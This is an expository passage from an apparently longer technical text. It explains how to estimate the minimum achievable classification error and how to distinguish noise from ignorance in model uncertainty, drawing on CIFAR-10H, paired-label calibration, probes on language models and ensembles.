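### The CIFAR-10H puzzle

The image set in the last calculation is CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers with ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For a companion set, CIFAR-10H, researchers asked about 50 people to classify each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Ishida and colleagues sorted the ten classes into two groups, in four different ways, and estimated the floor from the votes. In all four cases, a Vision Transformer model had a test error below the estimated floor, which should be impossible.

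Ushio and colleagues give the model's error in separating animals from everything else as 0.05%. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, gets a much higher floor of 1.2% from the human votes for a similar split.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test images, some of which also appear in the training set. The model's error rose slightly on a version of the test with the duplicates replaced. It rose much more on a new set of test images, but was still below the estimated unavoidable error.

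This happened because people had made the two sets of labels differently. For CIFAR-10, researchers searched the internet for pictures of a class, such as frogs, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, and had people remove the mislabeled ones. The CIFAR-10H raters saw only the tiny image and had to pick one of ten classes. Their task was harder, so they disagreed more, which raised the formula's estimate of the minimum error.

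Ishida and colleagues then tested the model against labels drawn at random from the human votes, so an image that 80% of people called an animal had an 80% chance of being labeled an animal. The model's error on these labels was equal to the floor or slightly above it. This suggests the floor was a roughly correct estimate of the minimum error in predicting what a random person would say about a tiny image, but not in predicting the original label.

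Both the model and the raters saw tiny images, so the information needed to tell a blurred bird from a blurred aeroplane was usually there, but people couldn't read it. A supervisor who took the raters' disagreement as proof that the images were ambiguous would have mistaken a hard question for an unanswerable one.

The same group collected votes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and this time scored the model against the votes from the start. The estimated lowest possible error was 3.48%, and the model's error was 3.85%.

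### Repairing distorted probabilities

Ushio and colleagues deal with soft labels whose probabilities are inaccurate but correctly ranked. Raters may be too cautious or too confident, as long as the cases they rate as more probable really are. The method also needs one true label for each case.

1. Sort the cases by stated probability.
2. Replace the stated probabilities with a sequence that never decreases and comes as close as possible, in squared error, to the true labels (0 or 1). Statisticians call this isotonic calibration.
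3. Average the smaller side of the new probabilities.

Suppose doctors say "90% A" for every file that fits both infections. At the hospital with tissue tests, 60% of patients with such files turn out to have A, so the second step replaces 90% with about 60%, and the estimated floor rises from 3% to about 12%. This correction requires true labels, which the archive lacks, so the hospital would have to assume that its own patients and doctors resemble those at the other hospital.

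Calibration alone is not enough to estimate the floor. If the 700 clear files are half A and half B, then 530 of the 1,000 patients had A, and a model that outputs 53% for every file is perfectly calibrated. The floor calculated from its probabilities is 47%. Ushio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the two classes are completely separable, so the floor is zero, but a constant output of 50% gives an estimate of 50%. Isotonic calibration avoids this problem because it keeps the differences among cases that the original order contained.

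The main test on artificial data used 10,000 points drawn from two overlapping clouds, where the unavoidable error is about 7.7%. The researchers set the soft labels too close to 50%. Estimates from these raw labels were far too high, and every calibration method tested came much closer. When the researchers scrambled the order of the labels without adding other noise, the estimates stayed almost indistinguishable from the true value as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, calibration against the original labels also reduced the inflated estimate to a reasonable level.

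Nobody knows the true floor for real data, so comparing estimators requires a trick. Ushio and colleagues used a test called FeeBee, which replaces a fraction ρ of the labels with coin tosses. The floor must then become

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) β.

If coin tosses replaced 20% of the labels, for instance, the archive's 12% error would become 19.6%. FeeBee penalises an estimator when its estimate falls outside the range set by this formula and the error of a known classifier. Isotonic calibration had an average penalty of 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST, while beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve, had penalties of 0.024 and 0.088. FeeBee assumes the original labels are correct, so it cannot detect mistakes in them.

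Work on ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses labels of that doubtful kind. Ishida and colleagues weighted reviewers' scores by the reviewers' stated confidence, then used the final decisions to convert them into probabilities of acceptance. They estimated the unavoidable error at 6.8% for 2017, a peak of 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023. Ushio and colleagues extended the data to 32,829 submissions up to 2025. They describe the unavoidable error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one.

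I don't think the data support that description.

The only labels are the conference's decisions, so the figure measures how well the average score predicts those decisions. If the committee consistently rejected one kind of good paper, and reviewers scored such papers low, the estimated minimum error would not rise.

### Nearest neighbours

A supervisor with true labels but no probabilities can compare similar cases. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. Let R be its error rate with unlimited data. For two classes, Cover and Hart's classic result is

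R ≥ β ≥ ½ · [1 − √(1 − 2R)].

In the archive, the nearest neighbour of an undecided file would be another undecided file. Two such patients had different infections with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so R is 0.3 × 0.48 = 14.4%. By the formula, the floor is between 7.8% and 14.4%. Like Fano's, the lower limit is too low because it would be exact only if every file left the same amount of doubt.

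*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) presents Snoopy, a system built around the lower limit. The user supplies labelled data and a target accuracy, and Snoopy reports whether the target is realistic. Nearest neighbours need enormous amounts of data when each case has many features, so Snoopy first uses existing neural networks to convert the cases into shorter lists of numbers. It tries many such conversions and keeps the lowest estimate, because a conversion can lose information but not add any, and so can never lower the unavoidable error. Having too little data also tends to raise the estimate.

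Both verdicts can be wrong. "Unrealistic" may only mean that there were too few cases or that every conversion discarded important information. "Realistic" may only mean that the lower limit on the error is loose. If the hospital asked for 90% accuracy when the best possible is 88%, Snoopy would still classify the target as realistic, because even with unlimited data it would estimate the unavoidable error at 7.8%.

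Snoopy takes little computing time, though. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it took just over 16 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with almost ten hours to train a strong model once. On versions of the CIFAR sets in which human raters had mislabelled between 9% and 40% of the images, Snoopy was faster and more accurate than the alternatives that Renggli and colleagues tried.

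### Disagreement measures the raters

Rater disagreement is the most convenient source of soft labels, but also the easiest to misread. Inoshita defines the probabilities behind such an error floor as the chance that a rater randomly chosen from a particular group, following particular instructions, gives each label. The floor therefore changes if the group or the instructions change, even if the files stay the same.

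When raters share a mistake, the floor looks too low. If every physician learned from the same outdated textbook that infection B never causes a rash, they will all answer "A" for every patient with a rash, including many who had B. Their agreement puts the estimated floor at zero for those files, and hiring another hundred physicians with the same training won't change the estimate.

Careless raters have the opposite effect. Suppose the votes would otherwise match the true probabilities, but raters click at random 10% of the time. The share of wrong votes then rises from 0% to 5% on the clear files and from 40% to 41% on the undecided files, which raises the estimated floor from 12% to 15.8%. The hospital might wrongly conclude that a model with 15% error could not be improved.

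Inoshita measured how much these problems matter for GoEmotions, a set of short texts labelled for emotion by about 3.4 raters each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the raw votes gave an error floor of 25.8%. A method that allows for the small number of raters gave 39.1%, while removing the estimated carelessness from the raw votes gave 19.7%. Depending on the method, between 38% and 103% of one classifier's errors were estimated to be unavoidable. Inoshita's checks supported only the claim that at least about a third of them were, and that claim applies to predicting a random rater's label.

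A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. If physicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them agree on only 68% of files. A model that learned from many such physicians could be right on far more than 68%.

Replacing the raters with a model does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling is a common adjustment that makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its answers. Khandale proved that this adjustment alone can move the estimated floor to any value between 0 and 50%. In one Fashion-MNIST task, the classifier's test error stayed at 0.15% while the estimated floor ranged from 0.016% to 15.9%. Choosing the setting with the best calibration did not identify a stable value. A supervisor who averages the model's reported uncertainty is measuring the model's confidence and may learn nothing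 about the files.

For this reason, Khandale recommends that anyone who publishes a floor should also explain how they produced the probabilities.

### What a floor is good for

An estimate of the lowest achievable error is most useful for detecting mistakes. If a model's error is clearly below the estimate, something is wrong with the model's test, the labels or the estimate itself.

Chance is the first explanation to consider for a low error count. On a test set of 1,000 patients with known infections and the archive's mix of files, the best reader would make 120 errors on average, but anything from about 103 to 137 would be unremarkable. A model that made 80 errors would therefore need an explanation other than chance, but one that made 110 would not.

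The test answers may have leaked into the training data. Ishida and colleagues cite a finding that about 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. Or the model may have information that wasn't used to estimate the floor, such as a ward number that reveals which infection a patient had. That could be a real discovery, and the hospital should check for it before dismissing the result.

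Bad labels are a likelier cause when the answers can't be recovered. Suppose somebody filled in "A" for all 300 undecided patients. A model that has learned to output "A" for these files will match every label and appear to make no errors. Nobody could do that by reading the files, so the hospital can infer that the labels reflect somebody's habit of guessing.

The estimated floor may also be wrong, as with CIFAR-10H. To guard against this, the supervisor should estimate the floor from separate labels of the same kind as those used to score the model. Inoshita splits each text's raters into two groups, using one to estimate the floor and the other to score the classifier.

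An error rate above the floor is harder to interpret, partly because the errors may not be equally serious. If missing B does three times as much harm as missing A, the best answer for an undecided file is "B", with an expected harm of 0.6 against 1.2 for "A". A model that follows this policy gets 18% of the archive wrong, but no other policy would have a lower expected harm. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the averaging method to errors that do unequal harm. When one class is rare, a model can get a low error rate by ignoring it. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore estimates the best possible balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes.

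A model with the lowest achievable error rate may still be badly overconfident. The error rate depends only on which infection the model rates most likely, so "certainly A" and "60% A" score the same on a file whose evidence doesn't settle the answer.

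## Telling noise from ignorance with repeated labels

Suppose a model answers "60% A" for a large group of files, and 60% of those patients did have A. The model is calibrated, but this could happen with two very different archives. In the first, every file in the group fits both infections equally well, as the 300 undecided files do. In the second, every file contains a remark in a nurse's shorthand that proves which infection the patient had, A in 60% of the files and B in the other 40%, but the model never learned to read the shorthand.

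The doubt in the first archive is noise, and every reader should expect to get at least 40% of the group wrong. In the second archive it is ignorance, and anyone who reads shorthand would make no errors. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ambiguity with coins. A model may give heads a 50% probability because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

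A file's true probability is the share of A among all patients who would leave exactly that file. In the first archive, this is 60% for every file. In the second, it is 100% for some files and 0% for others, and the model outputs the average. The supervisor wants to know how far the true probabilities are from the model's 60%.

### One label per case

If each file comes with only one label, a researcher cannot answer that question from the labels alone. If no two files are identical, we could turn the first archive into one like the second by tossing a coin that lands on A 60% of the time for every file that could exist, and making the result that file's permanent answer. Every true probability would then be 0% or 100%. But each new file the researcher collects would still have A with probability 60%, whatever labels the others had, so the researcher could not tell the two archives apart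 even with a million labels.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, worked out what this means for confidence intervals. Suppose a method produces an interval for the true probability of each new case, and 90% of the intervals contain it no matter what process generated the data. Barber proved that if inputs never repeat, the interval must also contain the case's actual label, counted as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. An interval that reaches 0 or 100% that often cannot be short. When the true probability is 60% for every file, the average length is at least

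1 − 0.1 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.875,

or 87.5 percentage points. Here 0.1 is the permitted failure rate and 0.4 is the probability of the rarer answer. The number of files doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

Single labels can still reveal ignorance. If a new reader splits the group into files that are nearly all A and files that are nearly all B, the old model's 60% was an average over different cases. A failed attempt to split the group proves much less. Johnson and colleagues note that researchers can find a lower bound on this kind of error, but that finding an upper bound is difficult.

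Most statistical methods avoid the problem by assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities, so labels from similar patients can replace repeated labels for one patient. This assumption is sensible when patients are compared by body temperature but risky when they are compared by free text, where "rash" and "no rash" differ by one short word. The supervisor has to justify the assumption using knowledge from outside the data.

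Exact repeats help too, even when there are few of them. If 1,000 patients each have one of 10,000 equally common kinds of record, about 50 pairs of patients will have matching records, just as two people in a small class often share a birthday. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, proved that intervals can shrink towards zero width when the number of common inputs is well below the square of the number of cases, and cannot when it is well above. Their procedure starts with guessed probabilities, measures their error on inputs that occur at least twice, and puts the same margin around each one. It can work even if most kinds of record never appear in the data.

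### What a second label adds

Take a group of files that the model cannot tell apart. Let p be a file's true probability of A and m the average of p over the group, here 0.6. Count a label as 1 for A and 0 for B. The variance of one label is m(1 − m), and the law of total variance splits it in two:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The equation holds because the first term on the right equals m − E[p²] and the second equals E[p²] − m², so E[p²] cancels when they are added. The first term is the average noise within a file. The second is the model's ignorance, measured by how much the true probabilities vary among files that get the same answer from the model. With one label per file, we can learn m, and therefore the total of 0.24, but not E[p²], which determines how the total divides.

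Now suppose each file has two labels, drawn independently. Both are A with probability p × p. Averaged over the group, that is E[p²], the missing quantity. The covariance of the two labels is therefore

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = P(both A) − m² = E[p²] − m² = Var(p).

The table applies this to the two archives and to a case in between. The model answers "60% A" in all of them.

| True probabilities in the group | Both labels A | Labels differ | Both labels B | Noise | Ignorance (covariance) |
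|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every file | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% for half the files, 30% for half | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 100% for 60% of files, 0% for 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |

The noise is always half the rate of disagreement. No file needs more than two labels, because the calculation pools pairs from the whole group. Ten pairs are usually enough to separate the extreme cases. One disagreement rules out the second archive, and in the first archive the chance that ten pairs all agree is 0.52¹⁰, about one in 700. (A positive covariance leaves open whether more data of the same kind would cure the ignorance or only data of a different kind.)

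The supervisor can also use pairs to measure the error of a badly calibrated model. If the model's probability is q, the product (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) averages (p − q)². For the model that put 90% on A for every undecided file, the product averages 0.09, the square of its 30-point error. The supervisor can calculate this without knowing that the right probability was 60%. The squared error against a single label would average 0.33, and nobody could tell how much of that was noise.

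### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it correctly estimates the average and variance of the true probabilities among cases it cannot tell apart. They prove that this is equivalent to being calibrated, in the ordinary sense, when predicting pairs of labels. Developers can therefore keep their usual training method, but give the model two independent labels for each input and train it to assign a high probability to the pair.

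The name of the paper comes from an analogy with exams. A student who doesn't know an answer can improve a guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, while an expert gains nothing from it. The supervisor measures how much the model gains:

1. The model gives the probability that the first label is A.
2. The supervisor tells the model that the first label was A, as if an expert had supplied it, and the model gives the probability that the second label is A.
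3. The supervisor multiplies the increase by the first probability:

V = P(A) × [P(A | first label is A) − P(A)].

In the first archive, learning one label doesn't help to predict the other, so V = 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0. In the second, one label determines the other, so V = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These are the covariances from the table. Johnson and colleagues call V the cheat-corrected variance. Real pairs of labels are needed only for training. Afterwards, the model's own guess replaces the first label, so the supervisor can calculate V for a new file that has no labels.

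V also gives a margin of error. If the model is calibrated on pairs, its probability differs from the true one by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. With V = 0.0005, at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within 10 percentage points of the model's. If the model is not well calibrated, a separate set of pairs shows how much to widen the margin. For questions with two possible answers, the resulting guarantee needs no assumptions about how the true probabilities depend on the inputs. Barber's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns data with one label per case.

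The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of tiny images, each classified by about 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people chose each class. The best pair-trained model estimated an average variance of 0.054, summed over the ten classes, and its actual squared error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which uses disagreement among its members to measure ignorance, estimated 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. Both predicted the original class 94.9% of the time. The researchers then scrambled the central pixels and added extra classes. The ensemble's error almost tripled, to 0.148, but its estimated variance was still 0.014. The pair-trained model estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

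In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Its training data paired two statements about the same digit. The researchers measured confidence as

C = P(statement) / P(statement | the first statement was the same),

which is 1 when seeing the statement first makes no difference. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" got 0.53, close to the share of digits that are even. A statement that spelled out "seven" got 0.094, close to one in ten, but "That's the number six" got 0.29, which looks too high. Some malformed statements scored above 10,000, although C cannot exceed 1 in a calibrated model. Even so, discarding statements with C far from 1 removed false ones at least as well as the other filters tested, such as ranking statements by their probability.

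C is of limited use on undecidable questions because it detects guesses that come from ignorance but not those that come from noise. Johnson and colleagues prove that 1 − C bounds how often a calibrated model gives an answer that could *never* be right for that input. For "A" in the second archive, C is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, and A is impossible for 40% of the files. In the first archive, C is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, because A is possible for every file. A filter based on C would therefore accept an unqualified "A" on all 300 undecided files, although about 120 of those answers would be wrong.

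### More than two labels

With two labels per file, we can estimate the average and variance of the true probabilities, but different mixtures can share both. In the middle row of the table, half the files had a 90% chance of being A and half had a 30% chance. Suppose that in another group, 22.5% of the files are certain to be A, 15% are certain to be B, and the other 62.5% have a 60% chance of being A. Both groups have an average of 60% and a variance of 0.09, so their pairs of labels have exactly the same frequencies. Yet the Bayes error is 20% for the group from the table and 25% for the new one. A third label can distinguish the groups, but the difference is small. All three labels are A for 37.8% of files in the group from the table and 36% in the new one.

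*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of labels, k. Its models predict a distribution of true probabilities, such as "half at 90%, half at 30%". A model is higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive the same predicted distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Nobody observes true probabilities, so the paper also defines a weaker condition that people can check with k labels per case. Under this condition, the model must correctly predict how often each combination of labels occurs. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and Johnson and colleagues' version is k = 2.

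A model that meets the condition for k gives the correct averages of p, p², …, pᵏ. Two labels are therefore enough to split the variance, but splitting the entropy accurately takes more, and recovering the full distribution can take many more. For questions with two answers, the average error in the probabilities is guaranteed to be at most 1/(2√k), so guaranteeing an error of at most five percentage points requires 100 labels per case.

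With few labels, the error can be large. If the true probability of an A label is 60% in every case, a model that predicts pairs of labels perfectly will predict that the share of A labels is 0% in 16% of cases, 50% in 48% and 100% in 36%. Anyone who reads those shares as true probabilities will be off by 29 percentage points on average. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) created simulated cases with known probabilities in *ProbabilityBench*, so they could measure this error separately from a model's error in predicting the labels.

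Developers can also apply the method to a finished model. They group cases by the model's ordinary predictions, collect k labels for a sample from each group, and use the observed label shares as the new prediction. In Ahdritz and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10H, the estimates of noise improved as k rose above two. The images with the most ignorance relative to noise were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognised easily. The images with the most noise were mainly poor or ambiguous ones on which people disagreed.

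### How many pairs are enough

For a single group of truly 60/40 files, the standard error of the estimated covariance is about 0.24/√n for n pairs, or 0.024 for 100 pairs and 0.0024 for 10,000. Estimating the covariance is harder when a model reports finely graded numbers, because hardly any two files get the same report.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, deal with this by adding a little random noise to the average and variance that the model reports, then using the altered numbers in place of the originals. This smooths out sudden jumps, so simple curves can describe how the true values depend on the report. They prove that with n pairs, the error in estimating second-order calibration then falls as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method can make it fall faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes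 roughly four times as many pairs. Without the added noise, or some other restriction such as fixed groups, the error might never shrink.

The same curves can correct the model. One predicts from the model's report whether the first label is A, and the other predicts whether both labels are A. Suppose the model reports 90% with a variance of 0.01, and for such reports the curves give 60% and 36%. The corrected report is 60%, with a variance of 0.36 − 0.6² = 0. Ciosek and colleagues tested this on an ensemble of 20 networks deliberately trained on only 24 examples. Its reported variance had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

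They also simulated a clinic that can refer borderline patients to a specialist panel, at a cost of 0.06 per patient. Some patients have a true probability near 50%, and referring them brings no benefit to offset the cost. Others have a hidden subtype that puts their true probability at 12% or 88%, and referring them is worth about 0.23 after the cost. The model predicts about 50% for both kinds of patient. Methods that corrected only the average referred almost nobody, while the second-order correction came close to the best possible policy. A supervisor deciding which files to send to a better reader faces the same choice.

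A similarly named test won't help with that choice. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among cases with the same reported distribution, A occurs as often as the distribution's average implies. One label per case is enough to check this, and the check can catch a model whose averages are wrong when it reports a wide spread. But Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the average. In either archive, a model could report no ignorance or a great deal and still pass, as long as 60% of the patients had A.

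### Facts that happened once

These methods need a second independent draw of the answer, but each patient in the archive had an infection only once. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for health outcomes and consider it inherent to the task.

Testing the same tissue twice doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the other hospital, which kept its samples, does this for patients with undecidable files. Apart from laboratory errors, the two results always agree, because they come from the same infection. Both are A for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the covariance is 0.24 and all the noise looks like ignorance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes the general point that a model trained on two copies of one label can estimate only the total uncertainty.

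Pairing patients with similar files can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose someone in the second archive pairs patients by their symptoms and ignores the shorthand. Both patients have A in 36% of pairs, so the covariance is zero and the doubt looks like noise, even though each file contains enough information to determine the answer. The pairing is valid only if the two records match in everything relevant to the infection. The method works for a form with five tick-boxes, because exact matches are common. But if the records are pages of free text, someone has to decide which differences matter, which is what the supervisor was using the pairs to find out.

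Two doctors who read the same file provide two labels, both sampled from medical opinion. If all doctors give "A" as their best guess on the undecided files, a model trained on their labels will assign A a probability of 100%, with no noise and no ignorance. The model will then match the doctors' opinions but be wrong about the patients. CIFAR-10H has the opposite problem, because disagreement in its labels counts as noise even where people just couldn't make out a tiny image.

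Pairs of opinions are still useful when the question is about opinion. In a test with real labels, Ciosek and colleagues took 300 items from a weather-sentiment dataset, each with votes from 20 workers, and looked for items on which two new workers would disagree. When auditing 5% of the items, their method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited. The best method that corrected only the average found 30.9, and a perfect ranking would have found 49.8. Ordinary models may gain less, because the researchers had built this model's reports so that neither the average nor the variance was informative by itself. The people who supply the labels must also work independently, because if a second doctor copies the first, noise will again look like ignorance.

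The method also suits any process that someone can repeat from the same starting point, such as a roll of a loaded die or a computer simulation. In one of Dai and colleagues' simulations, a memo includes some facts about a company and omits others, and all the facts together determine whether the company defaults. The archive likewise has a fixed answer and an incomplete record. But the simulation can redraw the omitted facts any number of times while keeping the same memo, and nobody can do that for a patient. The method also suits training a small model to imitate a larger one, since the larger model can answer the same question any number of times. Those answers show what the larger model would say, which may be wrong.

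Pairs cannot show whether a model's doubt about one patient's infection, or the colour of one dinosaur, reflects noise or ignorance. A developer might train a model on pairs from repeatable questions and hope that it also reports its ignorance correctly on ones that can't be repeated. The developer might instead look for the distinction in the model's internal activations. Either approach could work, but confirming that it did would require evidence other than pairs.

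## Telling noise from ignorance inside a language model

The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have very few good continuations, while "Vänern is" has many. A small language model may be equally unsure of the next word in both cases, but learning a fact would help only in the first. If the model's internal state differs between the two cases, a supervisor could tell noise from ignorance without paired labels. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use the lake to introduce the problem and offer two ways to look for that difference.

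### A larger model in place of the truth

Nobody knows the true probability of each next word in ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. Where the small model was unsure, they labelled its uncertainty as ignorance if the larger model was confident and as noise if the larger model was unsure too. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label. The probe is a weighted sum of the small model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. After training, the probe works without the larger model.

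The main test ran two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 65 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. It used places where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely words. The probe had to separate places where the larger model's entropy was near zero from places where it was about as high as the small model's. Its AUC was 0.93, meaning that it ranked a random place of the first kind above a random place of the second kind 93% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5, and the small model's entropy alone gave 0.54.

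The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, had an AUC of 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The probe is therefore less likely to have merely memorised which Wikipedia phrases precede a date or a name. Results were weaker for Pythia, a family of smaller models, with 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code. The task was also easier than real use, because the researchers left out places where the larger model was only somewhat unsure. With those included, the LLaMA probe's accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

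The labels are a more serious limitation. If the small model can't read a nurse's shorthand but the larger one can, the method correctly labels the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If neither model can read it, the method labels the uncertainty as noise, as it does for a file that fits both infections. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their second category is a catch-all that includes whatever neither model has learned. So a probe can establish at most that the larger model would also be uncertain. A developer supervising the best available model has no larger one to compare it with.

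Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, because they depend on the larger model's confidence and not on whether it is right. If the larger model had learned to answer "certainly A" on undecidable files, the method would label the small model's well-founded doubt as ignorance. Memorised text causes the same problem, because a model that has seen a passage before is confident about wording that nobody could have predicted.

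Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, need no larger model. Their substitute for the truth is the same model with the best possible prompt. They split total uncertainty as

total = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P),

where P\* is the true distribution of answers and P is the model's. The first term is noise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and counts as ignorance. If the true probability of A is 60% and the model gives 90%, the noise is 0.97 bits and the ignorance is 0.45 bits.

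Nobody can find the ideal prompt, but Bakman and colleagues prove that the ignorance is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the model's final internal states with and without that prompt. They estimate this distance from three directions in the activations, which they take to represent relying on the supplied text, understanding it and being honest. The resulting score beat existing methods at picking out wrong answers to questions about a supplied document. A hospital could use something like it to detect when a model answers from its training instead of the patient's file. But the ideal prompt is the same for every question, so it can't contain a separate missing fact for each patient, and this method too counts ignorance of such facts as noise.

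### Repeating a candidate answer

The second method from Ahdritz and colleagues needs no training and uses a larger model only to check the results. It relies on the idea that a model will adopt a suggested answer more readily when it lacks a fact than when it has learned that many answers are possible.

1. The model proposes several next words for a text.
2. For each proposal, the researcher builds a new prompt from the text with the proposed word added, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again.
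3. The model predicts the next word once more, and the researcher records the lowest entropy that any of the proposals produces.

A large fall in entropy means that the model copied the suggestion, which the method takes as a sign of ignorance.

The idea worked well in a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small model on coded questions, some with a fixed answer and others with a new answer drawn each time. The first bit of each question showed which kind it was. When the prompt included an answer, the model copied it for the fixed questions, right or wrong, and ignored it for the others. The method did much less well on real text. Its AUC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter one. On Pythia it did no better than the small model's own entropy. Even with LLaMA, removing the marker between the documents lowered the AUC from 0.68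 to 0.56.

When applied to the archive, the method has a flaw that better engineering wouldn't fix. Suppose the prompt contains an undecidable file followed by "A", and then the same file again. Both copies describe the same patient, so a good model will repeat the "A", and the test will wrongly attribute its uncertainty to ignorance. In the toy experiment, "noise" meant that the answer changed each time the question appeared. A patient's infection doesn't change between copies of the file, so the test repeats the mistake of testing one tissue sample twice.

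### Ensembles

An older way to look for ignorance is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points, then see whether they disagree. The usual measure is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one model gives A a probability of 90% and another gives 30%, the average is 60%, and the measure is 0.97 − 0.68 = 0.29 bits. If both give 60%, the measure is zero.

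Young proves two theorems about this measure, and in neither does the amount of disagreement depend on how much the models don't know.

The first concerns models that training pushes towards a single best prediction. In the building with two rooms and a hidden switch, all the data come from room 0 and the question is about the lamp in room 1. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50%, so with enough training every member of the ensemble reaches 50% and the disagreement disappears. To represent the ignorance, half the members would have to give the prediction for one position of the switch and half the prediction for the other. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version with a lamp that is wrong 10% of the time, where the true ignorance stays at 0.53 bits. The ensembles' estimate of it fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

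The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many different models fit the data perfectly. Take a linear model with more adjustable weights than training examples. Training changes only the combinations of weights that affect the fit, and the others keep their random starting values. If those starting values have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input x is

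α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that the training inputs don't cover. If the true weights themselves vary with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², and a programmer who doubles α quadruples the reported ignorance without changing what anyone knows. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula for the ensemble's variance had a median error of 1.9%.

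In this linear example, the ensemble still ranks new inputs correctly by how unfamiliar they are, since both variances grow with the same ‖Px‖², but it does not show how much ignorance each input involves. According to Young, real ensembles fall between the two cases. This fits the experiment on scrambled CIFAR-10H images, where an ensemble's estimated ignorance did not rise with its error.

### Sampling one model many times

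Training several large language models is expensive, so people usually ask one model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Semantic entropy, the best-known score based on these samples, is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer.

Sampling a model's answers estimates its probabilities, and more samples only make the estimate more precise. A model that gives A a probability of 60% will answer "A" about 60 times in 100, whether the file is undecidable or contains shorthand the model can't read. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a proof by Tomov and co-authors that scores based on consistency or ensembles are guaranteed to track ignorance only when there is no noise.

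Agreement among samples can also mislead. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. They rank the places to look by how much information each carries: the hidden state carries at least as much as the word probabilities computed from it, and those carry at least as much as the meanings of the answers. This ranking, another instance of the data processing inequality, is a reason to look inside the model, but the information may be there without anyone having a reliable way to extract it.

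### Several right answers, or an unclear question

The archive's question has one reading and one true answer per patient, but many questions people ask language models lack one or both, and uncertainty scores are unreliable on those questions.

To measure this, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a necessary detail, so the only correct response is to ask what the user means. Human annotators checked all the questions. The researchers then tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models: two Llama models, one Gemma model, one Qwen model and GPT-4.1.

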